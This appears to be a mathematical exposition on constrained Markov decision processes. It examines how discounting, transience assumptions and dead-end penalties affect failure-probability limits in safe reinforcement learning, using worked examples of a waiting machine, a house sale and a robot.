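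For infinite action sets, Dufour and Piunovskiy also require compactness and continuity, and they give an example of what can go wrong without them. At each play, a gambler picks a number n = 1, 2, 3, …, pays 2¹⁻ⁿ, and wins 1 with probability 2¹⁻ⁿ. Every play is fair. Under a stationary policy, the gambler's expected payments and expected winnings are both infinite, so the expected total is undefined. A gambler who picks 1, then 2, then 3 and so on pays 2 and wins 2 on average, for a total of 0, which is the best possible. Adding the limit action, "don't play", makes the action set compact and allows a stationary policy with the same total.

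The main application is the sale of a house. Each month the landlord receives one of six offers, from £100,000 to £200,000, which follow a Markov chain. An empty house costs £500 a month. The landlord can look for a tenant, who brings in a net £500 a month, but can't sell while the tenant is there. The landlord wants the highest expected price, with an expected selling time of at most 24 months and expected net upkeep of at most £10,000.

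Starting from the lowest offer and an empty house, a landlord following the optimal policy sells for £167,100 on average and reaches both limits. The landlord accepts the two highest offers, accepts the third highest with probability 0.31, and otherwise keeps the house. At the lowest offer, the landlord looks for a tenant with probability 0.82. The policy randomises in two states, which equals the number of limits. The model isn't transient, because the landlord could refuse every offer.

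Dufour and Piunovskiy say that their second assumption holds here because the unconstrained maximum for the price is £200,000. That is the maximum over actual policies, but their linear program also allows infinite visits. If the landlord waits infinitely often at every offer, each flow equation becomes ∞ = ∞, and the number of sales can be any number. The program for the price alone is therefore unbounded. Their solution is still correct because the 24-month limit makes expected visits finite, and every policy with finite expected visits has a stationary counterpart.

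### The machine that may wait forever

The machine with "fast" and free waiting has no such time limit. It should reach the goal as often as possible while failing with probability at most 0.10.

Suppose a stationary policy chooses "fast" with probability p at every visit to s. If p is positive, however small, the policy eventually chooses "fast" with probability 1, so the machine fails with probability 0.2. With p = 0.001, the machine waits about a thousand steps before starting work, but it is just as likely to fail as one that starts at once. Only p = 0 lowers the failure probability, to 0. The best stationary policy within the limit therefore never reaches the goal.

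Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin once to decide whether to work fast immediately or wait forever. It fails with probability 0.1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.4. No policy that fails with probability at most 0.1 can do better, because the probability of success is four times the probability of failure under every policy. The machine doesn't have to store the result of the toss. It can work fast with probability 1/2 on the first step and wait on all later steps, so it only needs to track the step number.

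The flow equation for s is

ρ_fast + ρ_wait = 1 + ρ_wait.

As with costly waiting, a finite ρ_wait forces ρ_fast = 1. A solver for the ordinary linear program would therefore find no solution with failure at most 0.10 and report that the task is impossible.

If ρ_wait may be infinite, the equation does not restrict ρ_fast. The failure limit then gives ρ_fast = 0.5, and the program's value corresponds to the correct success probability of 0.4. This value is correct only because the limit happens to be tight. With a limit of 0.30, the program would give ρ_fast = 1.5 and a success probability of 1.2, which is impossible.

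Even the correct solution gives the wrong stationary policy. Since ρ_wait is infinite, the rule for constructing σ makes the machine always wait. The excess over that policy includes half a fast step, with a main cost of −0.4. Each further copy lowers the main cost by another 0.4, so the argument for σ fails.

| Result | What the machine violates |
|---|---|
| Dufour, Horiguchi and Piunovskiy | Costs must be non-negative, but reaching the goal costs −1 |
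| *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* | Costs must be strictly positive, but waiting is free |
| Piunovskiy and Zhang, on optimal mixtures | Costs must be non-negative, and waiting forever must make some total infinite |
| Dufour and Piunovskiy | The program for the main cost alone must have a finite value, but it is −∞ |

A cost of 1 for not reaching the goal cannot replace the negative cost, because a machine that waits forever has no last step at which to incur it. A fixed cost per wait cannot add up to 1 either, because the total is zero if that cost is zero and infinite if it is positive.

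The coin policy is a mixture of two deterministic stationary policies, "always fast" and "always wait". In an absorbing model, the controller could replace this mixture with a stationary policy that randomises at each visit. That replacement fails here, but the example doesn't count against randomisation itself, because the coin policy is also randomised.

### Adding a safe way to stop

The repair is to give the machine a third action, "stop", which ends the episode without success or failure. If "stop" replaces "wait", every episode lasts exactly one step, and the program becomes

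- maximise 0.8·ρ_fast
- subject to ρ_fast + ρ_stop = 1 and 0.2·ρ_fast ≤ 0.10.

The solution is ρ_fast = ρ_stop = 0.5. The stationary policy that chooses each action with probability 1/2 succeeds with probability 0.4, as the coin policy did.

Every policy now also has a last step, so the modeller can assign a cost to failing to reach the goal. "Stop" costs 1 and "fast" costs 0.2 on average. Because all costs are non-negative and every policy ends, the theorems of Dufour, Horiguchi and Piunovskiy and of Piunovskiy and Zhang both apply.

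"Wait" can also stay in the model. A stationary policy that chooses "fast" with probability p and "stop" with probability q at each visit eventually works fast with probability p/(p + q). It meets the limit whenever p ≤ q, even if it spends most of its time waiting. With the original reward, the program restricted to finite visits again gives the optimum of 0.4. The assumption of Dufour and Piunovskiy still fails, since infinite waiting remains a solution. If the modeller instead uses the charge for not reaching the goal, waiting must also cost a small positive amount, or the machine could avoid the charge by waiting forever.

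Adding "stop" gives the machine no new outcomes. It records in the state the decision never to work, which the coin policy had to keep in memory or infer from the step number. A controller can carry out "stop" by waiting forever, provided that waiting is harmless. But a hovering drone will run out of battery, so its model needs a landing action with the true risk of landing, which a zero-cost "stop" in mid-air would hide.

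A time limit like the landlord's wouldn't have fixed the original machine example. The landlord can always end the episode by selling, but the only way to end the machine's episode carries a failure risk of 0.2, so any finite limit on expected time would have made the task infeasible.

### Generality and computation

A theory that doesn't assume policies end covers idling, selling and stopping in one framework, and the modeller doesn't have to prove in advance that every policy finishes. In a finite model with non-negative costs, this generality takes little extra work. The deletion procedure, applied only to actions whose costs are all zero, leaves exactly the free states. The modeller can declare these to be goals and solve the ordinary linear program for the rest. If the starting state is free, the optimal policy may be to do nothing, which is a sign that the model includes no cost for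 leaving the job undone.

Negative costs make checking harder. Dufour and Piunovskiy's second assumption involves J + 1 separate programs over visits that may be infinite, but a standard solver works only with finite numbers. For the waiting machine without a failure limit, such a solver would return a best main cost of −0.8, even though the program has no lower bound once infinite waiting is allowed. Because −0.8 looks reasonable, the modeller could easily conclude that the theorem applies and then look for a stationary optimum that doesn't exist.

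For models with infinitely many states, dropping transience also means that Altman's finite approximations, which rely on it, can no longer be used. The theorems for models without transience prove that good policies exist but do not give a comparable method for computing them.

Simulation also becomes less reliable. In a uniformly absorbing model, some run length is long enough to capture nearly all of any bounded cost under every policy. Without uniform absorption, no such length exists. If the machine works fast with probability 0.001 at each step, only about 1.9% of simulated episodes will have failed after 100 steps. The policy appears well within the 10% limit, but its true failure probability is 20%.

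## Discounting instead: the case for it and its effect on a safety limit

The machine that can wait forever broke an assumption in every theorem of the last section. A discount factor γ below 1 removes the difficulty without any assumption about endings. If a cost at step t counts only γᵗ times its amount, the machine's flow equation becomes

ρ_fast + ρ_wait = 1 + γ·ρ_wait,

where ρ now stands for discounted visits. These add up to at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so ρ_wait can no longer be infinite. But a failure at step 500 now counts for much less than a failure at step 1, and a limit on the probability of failure makes no such distinction.

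### What a discount buys

If no one-step cost is larger than c̄ in absolute value, the discounted total lies between −c̄/(1 − γ) and c̄/(1 − γ) under every policy, so the modeller doesn't have to check whether episodes end, whether the controller can reach the goal, or what sign the costs have. Every policy also has a stationary counterpart with the same expected discounted visits to each state-action pair, so the controller can ignore the step number.

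Discounting also makes value iteration reliable. If two guesses at the optimal cost differ by at most D in every state, then after one round the values of each action differ by at most γD, and so do the minima over actions. Each round therefore multiplies the error by at most γ, and Bellman's equation has only one bounded solution. In the free-waiting example of Bertsekas and Yu, where the undiscounted equation has many solutions, the discounted one is v = min(γv, 2), whose only solution is the correct value, 0.

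A discount also rules out phantom solutions of the flow equation, so the modeller doesn't need the extra condition of Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau.

These advantages matter a lot in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a policy from experience without knowing the transition probabilities. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes a limit on the expected discounted cost as one of the field's most popular safety constraints. One attraction it mentions is that if reward and cost share a discount factor γ, the value of "reward plus λ times cost" is the value of the reward plus λ times the value of the cost. A Lagrangian method can then treat the two as one signal. The method *CSPO* (2026) also discounts its cost limits with the same γ as the reward.

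### Discounting as a random ending

Suppose that after each step an outside event ends the process with probability 1 − γ, whatever the state and action. The probability that this event has not happened by step t is γᵗ, so the expected undiscounted total cost with the event equals the expected discounted total cost without it.

Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, make this argument by drawing the episode length from a geometric distribution. Their formula has an extra factor of 1 − γ because they use the probability that the episode length equals t instead of the probability that it is at least t. The factor doesn't change which policy earns the most, but it would change the meaning of a fixed limit.

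Let F be the step on which the machine fails. The discounted total failure cost is E[γ^F], where runs in which the machine never fails contribute 0. This is the probability that the machine fails before the outside event ends the process.

Discounting gives the right quantity when an outside event can end the process after each step with a fixed probability. For example, suppose the owner of a survey drone withdraws it after any given flight with probability 1%. Crashes it would have had after withdrawal never happen, so a limit on failure should leave them out, and γ = 0.99 does so exactly.

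A constant discount factor requires the hazard to be the same in every state and under every action. If the owner is more likely to withdraw a worn-out drone, the discount factor has to vary with the state. Feinberg and Huang show that a discount factor that depends on the state and action is another way of writing transition rates that don't sum to 1. The modeller may as well add withdrawal to the transition probabilities as one more absorbing state, and can then also assign it a cost.

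Discounting never changes whether a probability is zero. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a discounted value for arriving safely at a base set, which is larger for earlier arrivals. For a fixed policy, this value is positive in exactly the same states as the undiscounted probability of arriving. The same holds for failure, since E[γ^F], where F is the time of failure, is zero only if the machine never fails. Any discount therefore preserves a requirement that failure be impossible, but it may not preserve a 10% limit on the probability of failure.

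### Turning a transient model into a discounted one

In some models a discount changes nothing, because the modeller can derive it from the transition probabilities. The method goes back to Alan Hoffman and Arthur Veinott, and Feinberg and Huang call it the Hoffman–Veinott transformation.

It applies to models that are transient in their sense, which have a function μ that bounds the cost still to come and a constant K. In a finite model, μ(x) can be the longest expected lifetime from x under any policy, and K the largest of these lifetimes. The transformed model has the same live states and actions, with these changes:

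- A step from x costs c(x,a)/μ(x) instead of c(x,a).
- The discount factor β is any number from (K − 1)/K up to, but not including, 1.
- The probability of moving from x to a live state y is q(y|x,a)μ(y)/(βμ(x)).
- Any probability left over leads to an additional absorbing state, where nothing costs anything.

The new probabilities sum to at most 1 because each step multiplies the expected value of μ by at most 1 − 1/K, and β is at least 1 − 1/K.

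To see that costs carry over, follow one history x₀, x₁, …, x_t. Its new probability is the product of the new transition probabilities. The factors μ(x₁), …, μ(x_{t−1}) each appear once above and once below the line, so they cancel. What remains is the old probability times μ(x_t)/(βᵗμ(x₀)). The discount βᵗ and the division of the last cost by μ(x_t) cancel everything except μ(x₀). The history therefore contributes its old amount divided by μ(x₀), and summing over histories gives

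new discounted total = old undiscounted total / μ(x₀).

For the machine with "fast" and "careful", μ(s) = 4 and K = 4, so the smallest possible discount factor is 3/4. In the new model, a careful step costs 1/4 and returns the machine to s with probability 0.75 × 4/(0.75 × 4) = 1, so a machine that always works carefully never leaves s. Its total discounted cost is (1/4)/(1 − 3/4) = 1, and multiplying by μ(s) gives the original 4 steps. "Fast" costs 1/4 once, which gives 1 step after the same multiplication.

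Feinberg and Huang use the transformation for problems without limits, but it also works for problems with them. The factor 1/μ(x₀) is the same for every cost and every policy, so dividing each limit by μ(x₀) leaves the same policies feasible. The machine's limit of 0.10 on the probability of failure becomes 0.025. "Always careful" now has a failure cost of 0.01/4 = 0.0025 per step, or 0.01 in total, which is 40% of the new limit, just as its original total of 0.04 was 40% of the old one.

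If the starting state is random, costs from different starting states shrink by different factors, and the modeller has to correct for this. Let M be the average of μ over the starting distribution η. If the new model starts in state x with probability η(x)μ(x)/M, all totals shrink by the same factor, 1/M, and the limits become d_j/M.

The transformation gives transient models the theory of discounted ones, including optimality equations with a unique solution in the appropriate class and optimal stationary policies. It also carries over bounds on computing time. Feinberg and Huang show that, for a finite model with n states and m state-action pairs, policy iteration takes at most on the order of (m − n)K log K iterations. The linear program gets no easier, because when they write it out for the transformed model and change variables, they recover the undiscounted flow equation.

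The value of β doesn't affect the results, because the transition probabilities adjust to it. With β = 0.9, a careful step returns the machine to s with probability 0.75/0.9, or 5/6, and the total is still (1/4)/(1 − 0.9 × 5/6) = 1. A modeller who instead multiplies costs by γᵗ and leaves the transitions unchanged adds a random ending that the task doesn't have. For the machine that can wait, no β works because no finite μ(s) exists.

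### What a freely chosen discount does to a failure limit

Suppose a robot works for 1,000 steps and has a chance of 0.001 of failing on each step, as long as it hasn't failed already. It fails at some point with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. With γ = 0.99, its discounted failure cost is

0.001 × [1 + (0.99 × 0.999) + (0.99 × 0.999)² + …] ≈ 0.001/0.01099 ≈ 0.091,

where the sum has 1,000 terms. The robot meets a discounted limit of 0.10 and still fails in most of its episodes.

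With γ = 0.99, the imagined outside event ends the process after 100 steps on average, so the figure of 0.091 mostly reflects the first few hundred steps. The time these steps take depends on how often the robot makes a decision. At 10 decisions per second, 100 steps take 10 seconds. If an engineer speeds the controller up to 100 decisions per second and keeps γ = 0.99, 100 steps take 1 second, and the safety limit becomes weaker even though its value hasn't changed.

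Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, put the random ending into the constraint. They draw a random step, which equals t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, and require the process to survive through that step with at least a given probability. If "survive" means not to have failed, the survival probability is 1 minus the discounted failure cost. A robot with a failure chance of 0.001 per step and no time limit therefore has a survival probability of 0.909 at γ = 0.99, although it is certain to fail eventually. Milosevic and colleagues state that their constraint averages survival over the random step and isn't a hard guarantee for each step.

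In that example the controller had no choices. The waiting machine shows what happens when a controller can exploit the discount. With γ = 0.99, the task is to maximise the discounted probability of reaching the goal while keeping the discounted probability of failure at or below 0.10. The linear program is

- maximise 0.8·ρ_fast
- subject to ρ_fast + 0.01·ρ_wait = 1 and 0.2·ρ_fast ≤ 0.10.

The solution is ρ_fast = 0.5 and ρ_wait = 50, so the stationary policy chooses "fast" with probability 0.5/50.5, or about 0.0099, at each step. It waits 100 times on average before working fast. It is certain to work fast eventually, so its true probability of failure is 0.2, twice the limit.

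In the discounted model, the outside event ends half of all episodes before the machine does any work, so it takes the place of the "stop" action that the task needed. But the real machine has no such event, and it eventually does the risky work in every episode.

A machine that doesn't randomise can achieve nearly the same thing by waiting 69 steps and then working fast. Its discounted probability of failure is 0.2 × 0.99⁶⁹, just under 0.10, because under a discounted limit a postponed failure counts as partly prevented.

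The same γ does little harm in the machine's original task, where "careful" replaces "wait" and no policy takes more than 4 steps on average. If we discount both the number of steps and the failure cost at γ = 0.99, the linear program gives a policy whose true probability of failure is 0.102. With γ = 0.9, that probability is 0.116.

### How close to 1 the discount has to be

The size of the error depends on how long episodes last. Suppose that each one-step cost is at most c_max in size. At step t, discounting removes a share 1 − γᵗ of the cost, and

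1 − γᵗ = (1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γᵗ⁻¹) ≤ (1 − γ)t.

Adding this up over the steps 0, 1, …, T − 1 of an episode and taking the average gives

|undiscounted total − discounted total| ≤ (1 − γ)·c_max·E[T(T − 1)]/2.

The error therefore grows with the square of the episode length. For "always careful", E[T(T − 1)]/2 = 12 and the expected failure cost per step is 0.01, so the bound at γ = 0.99 is 0.0012. Discounting lowers the failure cost from 0.04 to 0.0388, so the bound is almost exact.

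For the robot with 1,000 steps, E[T(T − 1)]/2 is about 264,000. With a failure cost of 0.001 per step, the bound on the error is 264(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the bound is 2.64, which is useless because an error in a probability can't exceed 1. To bring the bound down to 0.01, 1 − γ has to be about 0.00004 or less.

If the expected time left is at most K from every live state under every policy, one error bound holds for all policies. The expected time left after step t is at most K times the probability that the episode is still running. Summing over t = 1, 2, … shows that E[T(T − 1)]/2 is at most K(K − 1), so the error is at most (1 − γ)·c_max·K(K − 1). For the machine with "careful", K(K − 1) = 12, and E[T(T − 1)]/2 equals 12 under "always careful".

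A failure cost can't exceed 1 over the whole episode, so its error is also at most (1 − γ)(E[T] − 1). This bound grows only linearly with the expected length, but it still isn't useful for the waiting machine. The optimal stationary policy for a given γ chooses "fast" with probability (1 − γ)/(2 − γ) and waits 1/(1 − γ) times on average, so the bound is 1 for every γ.

| γ | Robot with 1,000 steps: discounted failure (true value 0.632) | Waiting machine: chance of "fast" per step | Waiting machine: true failure |
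|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 0.0099 | 0.20 |
| 0.999 | 0.433 | 0.0010 | 0.20 |
| 0.9999 | 0.607 | 0.0001 | 0.20 |

Raising γ corrects the figure for the robot, but the waiting machine's optimal policy changes with γ. As γ approaches 1, the machine waits longer and its true probability of failure stays at 0.2.

A larger γ also makes computation slower. Value iteration is guaranteed to reduce its error to 1% of the starting size within about 460 rounds at γ = 0.99, but only within about 46,000 at γ = 0.9999. Estimates from simulation also become noisier, which makes it harder for a learning program to detect the effect of a single action. If each step adds independent noise with variance 1 to the cost, the discounted total has variance 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 50 at γ = 0.99 and 5,000 at γ = 0.9999.

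In a transient model, using no discount is better than using a γ very close to 1. Feinberg and Huang prove that the undiscounted updates contract by the factor (K − 1)/K, if one measures errors relative to μ. For the machine with "careful", that factor is 3/4. Raising γ is therefore a reliable remedy mainly in models that don't need a discount, and a poor one where policies can run indefinitely. Discounting may still be worthwhile in a transient model with a very large K, where a somewhat smaller γ saves a lot of computation and the modeller can tolerate a known error.

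### Tightening the limit

If the discounted total understates failure, an obvious reply is to lower the limit. Suppose that only failures up to step T matter, where T is now a fixed number. Each of them has a weight of at least γᵀ, so

P(failure by step T) ≤ E[γ^F]/γᵀ.

A discounted limit of δγᵀ therefore guarantees that the true probability of failing by step T is at most δ.

The discounted theorem of Paternain and colleagues amounts to applying this limit to the expected discounted number of steps outside a safe set. Their guarantee holds only up to the chosen step T. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.10 and T = 999, a machine that waits for 1,068 steps and then works fast satisfies the tightened limit but still fails with probability 0.2. For undiscounted episodes of fixed length, their guarantee covers the whole episode.

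In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) bound the probability of leaving the safe set when the full correction is not applied. They spread the permitted risk δ evenly over steps 0, 1, …, T of an episode, so each step may be unsafe with probability δ/(T + 1) on average. If the discounted version of this constraint holds, the true probability of leaving the safe set is at most δκ, where κ is the average of γ⁻ᵏ over k = 0, 1, …, T. That probability therefore exceeds δ by at most δT(1 − γ)/(2γᵀ).

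With 1,000 steps and δ = 0.10, the guarantee is 0.105 at γ = 0.9999 and 0.172 at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.99, κ is about 2,300, so there is no guarantee. Mestres and colleagues note that dividing the permitted risk by κ restores the exact guarantee but makes the constraint more conservative. This again gives a discounted limit of δγᵀ.

How conservative the tightened limit is depends on when the risk arises. At γ = 0.99 the limit is about 0.0000044. A policy with a 1% chance of failing on the first step and no risk afterwards is well within a true limit of 10%, but it exceeds the tightened limit by a factor of more than 2,000. To prove that the tightened problem has a solution, Paternain and colleagues assume that there is a policy whose probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most γᵀ(1 − γ)δ, here about 4 in 100 million. In their undiscounted theorem for the same number of steps, they assume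 a policy with a probability of δ/(T + 1), or 1 in 10,000.

A milder correction assumes that costs arise evenly over time. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) converts a permitted rate of dangerous actions per step, d_rate, into the discounted limit d_rate(1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ) for an episode of N steps. For a failure probability of 0.10 over 1,000 steps, the rate is 0.0001 and the discounted limit is about 0.01. The conversion works well for a robot whose risk is the same on every step. But a machine that waits for 299 steps before working fast also meets the limit, even though its true failure probability is 0.2.

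*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (2025) has a lemma that seems to contradict these examples. According to the lemma, a discounted cost limit is a conservative substitute for a limit on the probability of ever violating a constraint, provided that γ is close enough to 1 and the horizon is short enough. The paper calls part of the argument heuristic. Adding up every unsafe step overstates the probability of at least one violation, while discounting understates it, so the discounted limit is conservative only if the overstatement is larger. If failure ends the episode and incurs a single cost of 1, there is no overstatement, and the discounted cost understates the probability of failure.

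No limit on discounted totals can fix the waiting machine, because two of its policies have the same discounted visits but different probabilities of failure. The stationary policy that chooses "fast" with probability 0.0099 at each step fails with probability 0.2. The policy that works fast on the first step with probability 1/2 and otherwise waits forever fails with probability 0.1. Both have ρ_fast = 0.5 and ρ_wait = 50 at γ = 0.99, so any limit on discounted totals permits both or neither. If the modeller halves the limit to 0.05, the stationary solution waits about three times as long and still fails with probability 0.2.

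Even when episodes end under every policy, no single factor correctly converts total cost to discounted cost for all policies, because their episodes differ in length. At γ = 0.9, the discounted failure cost of "always fast" equals its true value of 0.20, because the policy acts only once. For "always careful", the discounted cost is 0.031 instead of 0.04. A discounted threshold that is exact for one of these policies is therefore wrong for the other.

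### Evidence from robots and simulations

The experimental evidence in favour of discounting the safety cost is thin. Mestres and colleagues trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone, and they report that a γ below 1 performed better in practice than γ = 1. They also changed the cost function by adding a penalty for coming close to the boundary of the safe set, so the discount may not explain all of the improvement. The approach is still worth taking seriously, since an exact constraint is of little use if the learning program can't find a good policy for it. Their bound also shows how much safety may have been lost through discounting, as long as the episode is short compared with 1/(1 − γ).

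Milosevic and colleagues compared their survival constraint with limits on cumulative cost in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In their method, a violation reduces the probability that the process continues, which lowers the weight of all later rewards. They prove that the survival probability doesn't generally determine the cumulative cost. Even with two states and two actions, the cost can grow arbitrarily large while the survival probability stays fixed. However, the two constraints are equivalent for a suitable choice of limits if accumulated violations follow an exponential distribution at the random horizon. The experiments supported this prediction of when a survival constraint could replace a cost limit. Both constraints contain the same discount, so the comparison doesn't test whether a discounted limit controls the true probability of failure.

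### Discounting only the reward

The remaining reply is to discount the main objective but not the failure limit. The failure cost totals at most 1 per episode, so it is finite without a discount under every policy, even one that never ends the episode. The discount is then needed only to keep the total reward finite. Wachi and colleagues allow separate discount factors for reward and cost in their general formulation, and their constraint on the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is undiscounted.

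For the waiting machine this gives the right answer, which is again to work fast on the first step with probability 1/2 and otherwise wait forever. This policy can succeed only on the first step, so the discount doesn't reduce its reward of 0.4.

The drawback is that a stationary policy may no longer be enough. The policy for the waiting machine already has to depend on the step number, and this can also happen when every policy ends. If the machine with "fast" and "careful" has its steps discounted at γ = 0.9 and keeps the undiscounted failure limit of 0.10, the best stationary policy still chooses "fast" with probability 0.13 at each visit, and its discounted number of steps is 2.42. A policy that chooses "fast" with probability 0.375 on the first step and always works carefully afterwards also fails with probability 0.10, but its discounted number of steps is only 2.30. Without the discount,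 the two policies have the same occupation measure and take 2.875 steps on average.

The linear program has the same difficulty. The reward depends on discounted visits and the failure limit on undiscounted ones, and each kind has its own flow equation. A program that includes both must also ensure that both come from the same policy, which reintroduces products of unknowns. Adding the step number to the state avoids these products but multiplies the number of unknowns by the number of steps. The undiscounted flow equation can also have phantom solutions again.

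A limit on the true probability of failure has a drawback too, since it gives learning programs noisy estimates of how to improve a policy. The noise arises in the formula that Mestres and colleagues use because it multiplies a term for each action by the outcome of the entire episode. If the outcome is just "safe" or "unsafe", a failure at step 900 counts against an action at step 3. Subtracting a baseline can reduce the noise without biasing the result. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) nevertheless argues for constraining the probability directly, and derives bounds that indicate a better trade-off between safety and performance than a cumulative cost limit offers.

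*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) combines undiscounted past costs with discounted future ones. It adds an undiscounted running total of the safety cost to the state, so the controller can account for the remaining budget. When estimating future values, it applies the same discount factor to all signals. Costs already incurred therefore count in full, but a distant failure counts for less than an imminent one.

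## Failure states and dead ends: penalty, constraint or separate objective

In shortest path theory, an episode can end only at the goal. The earlier sections treated the machine's failure as a second ending, so an episode with "fast" or "careful" always finished at a finite expected cost. If only the goal counts as an ending, the failure state is a dead end. Suppose the machine continues to incur a cost of 1 per step after it fails. "Always fast" then has a 20% chance of infinite total cost, and "always careful" has a 4% chance. Every policy risks failure, so every policy has infinite expected cost, and we can no longer use expected cost to distinguish a 4% risk from a 20% risk.

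The modeller can assign a finite penalty to failure, maximise the probability of success first and consider cost second, or keep failure as an absorbing state and limit the probability of entering it. These approaches lead to different policies for the machine.

### Three classes of problem

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define three classes of shortest path problem with dead ends:

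- Avoidable dead ends (SSPADE): from the known starting state, some policy reaches the goal with certainty, and every policy that might not reach it has infinite cost.
- Unavoidable dead ends with a finite price D (fSSPUDE). Their example is a traveller who may miss a concert in another city and would lose only the price of the ticket.
- Unavoidable dead ends with an infinite price (iSSPUDE). Their example is an ascent of Mount Everest, where a dead end means that a climber dies.

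Even when dead ends are avoidable, value iteration over the whole state space does not converge, because the estimated cost of a dead end grows without bound. Heuristic search still works, because the growing estimates steer it away from dead ends, though some search algorithms need a small change to terminate.

With a finite penalty D, the obvious rule is to charge D on entering a dead end and stop. Kolobov and colleagues point out that this rule can give a state that can reach the goal a higher expected cost than a dead end. Suppose D = 100 and a state's only action costs 1.01, reaches the goal with probability 0.01 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost from that state is 1.01 + 99 = 100.01, compared with 100 for a dead end. They add that a larger D doesn't help, but that is because the action's cost in their example grows with D. If the cost stays at 1.01, a penalty of 200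 gives the state an expected cost of 199.01, which is less than the dead end's 200.

Their solution is to let the controller give up in any state for a payment of D. The least expected cost then satisfies

v(x) = min{ D, min over a of [c(x,a) + Σ q(y|x,a) v(y)] }.

This is an ordinary shortest path problem with one more action, which leads straight to the goal and costs D. A proper policy always exists, so the standard algorithms and their guarantees apply. The machine gives up if D is below 1.25, works fast if D is between 1.25 and 18.75, and works carefully if D is higher.

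Giving up and failing carry the same penalty in this model. That works for the concert example, where the traveller loses the ticket either way. But if a robot can either stay at its charger or fall down the stairs, the modeller should penalize the two outcomes separately.

### Success first, cost second

If the penalty for a dead end is infinite, Kolobov and colleagues choose a policy in two stages. They first find the policies with the highest probability of reaching the goal, then choose the one among them with the lowest expected cost over successful runs.

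The first stage finds the highest probability P(x) of reaching the goal from each state. It equals 1 at the goal, and elsewhere it satisfies

P(x) = max over a of Σ q(y|x,a) P(y).

For the machine with "fast" and "careful", careful work gives P(s) = 0.24 + 0.75·P(s), so P(s) = 0.96. The equation may have other solutions when the controller can delay indefinitely. With "fast" and "wait", it becomes P(s) = max(0.8, P(s)), which every number from 0.8 to 1 satisfies. An algorithm that starts from the optimistic guess of 1 would stop immediately and return 1 instead of the correct value, 0.8. Kolobov and colleagues therefore have the algorithm find and remove traps, which are sets of states where the apparently best actions can keep the process circulating forever.

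The second stage keeps only the actions that attain the maximum and replaces each transition probability with

q(y|x,a)·P(y)/P(x).

This is the probability of the move given that the run eventually succeeds. The Hoffman–Veinott transformation reweighted transitions in the same way, with the cost bound μ in place of P. The new model has no dead ends, so it is an ordinary shortest path problem. For the machine, a careful step now returns to s with probability 0.75 and reaches the goal with probability 0.25. The optimal policy is to always take the careful step, which reaches the goal in 4 steps on average.

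This ranking always puts the policy with the lower probability of failure first, however much slower it is. Careful work would rank above "always fast" even if it took a million steps on average and failed with probability 0.199.

Kolobov and colleagues prove that every problem has a finite threshold for the penalty D, above which the two criteria have the same optimal policies. For the machine, the threshold is 18.75. They know of no principled way to choose D in advance, but they consider a sufficient value easy to guess in most problems. A guess can still be too low. In the machine example, a penalty of 15 looks large next to an episode of 1 to 4 steps, but "always fast" is still optimal under it.

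In their experiments, a guessed penalty of 500 gave a policy that was optimal under both criteria on all 21 benchmark problems, most of which had unavoidable dead ends. The finite-penalty version was at least ten times as fast to solve. Raising the penalty to 500 million changed the running time by a factor of at most 1.5, because the heuristics detected most dead ends immediately. Without those heuristics, running times rose by orders of magnitude.

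The search for traps explains most of the difference in speed. It was slowest in problems where the goal was reachable with certainty, because the algorithm has to examine every reachable state to confirm that its initial guess of 1 for the probability of reaching the goal is correct. This check also proves that a proper policy exists, which ordinary shortest path algorithms assume.

### A price or a limit

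A penalty d on failure works like the multiplier λ in the Lagrangian method, so the machine's optimal policy switches from "always fast" to "always careful" at d = 18.75.

| Rule for the machine | Policy | Expected steps | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price on failure below 18.75 | Always fast | 1 | 0.20 |
| Price on failure above 18.75 | Always careful | 4 | 0.04 |
| Success first, then cost | Always careful | 4 | 0.04 |
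| Failure limit of 0.10 | "Fast" with probability 0.13 at each visit | 2.875 | 0.10 |

(The first row excludes the option of giving up.) Raising the penalty from 18 to 20 cuts the probability of failure from 0.20 to 0.04 in a single step. At exactly 18.75 every policy is equally good, so the modeller still needs the limit on the probability of failure to find the right mixture.

Kolobov and colleagues give a starker example of a tie. One action costs 3 and always reaches the goal. Another costs 1 and leads to a dead end half the time. With a dead-end penalty of D = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so a solver may return either, although the first reaches the goal twice as often.

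There may also be a useful deterministic policy that no failure penalty selects. Suppose the machine has a third way to work, "medium", which takes 3 steps on average and fails with probability 0.10 over the episode. It is the fastest deterministic stationary policy within the limit. Yet its total of 3 + 0.1d is always above the lower of the other two totals, so no value of d makes it optimal. The gap is smallest at d = 18.75, where its total is 4.875 and the other two are both 4.75.

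Penalties also need retuning when the task changes. Suppose wear makes careful work half as fast, so it takes 8 steps on average and still fails with probability 0.04. The tie between the two policies moves to d = 43.75. With d = 20, the optimal policy would now be "always fast", and the failure rate would jump from 4% to 20% even though the safety settings had not changed. Under a limit of 0.10, the failure rate would have stayed the same and the expected time would have risen.

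Penalties still have advantages over limits. They need no randomisation, because an unconstrained shortest path problem has a deterministic optimal policy, and they never make a task infeasible. They also make explicit how many steps avoiding a failure is worth, which a limit leaves implicit. With a limit of 0.10 on each of two machines, one may take 18.75 extra steps for each failure it avoids, while the other, whose careful mode takes 40 steps, takes about 244. Shifting one percentage point of permitted failure from the first machine to the second would save more than two steps per pair of episodes, with no more failures in total. Optimising both machines with the same penalty would achieve such savings automatically.

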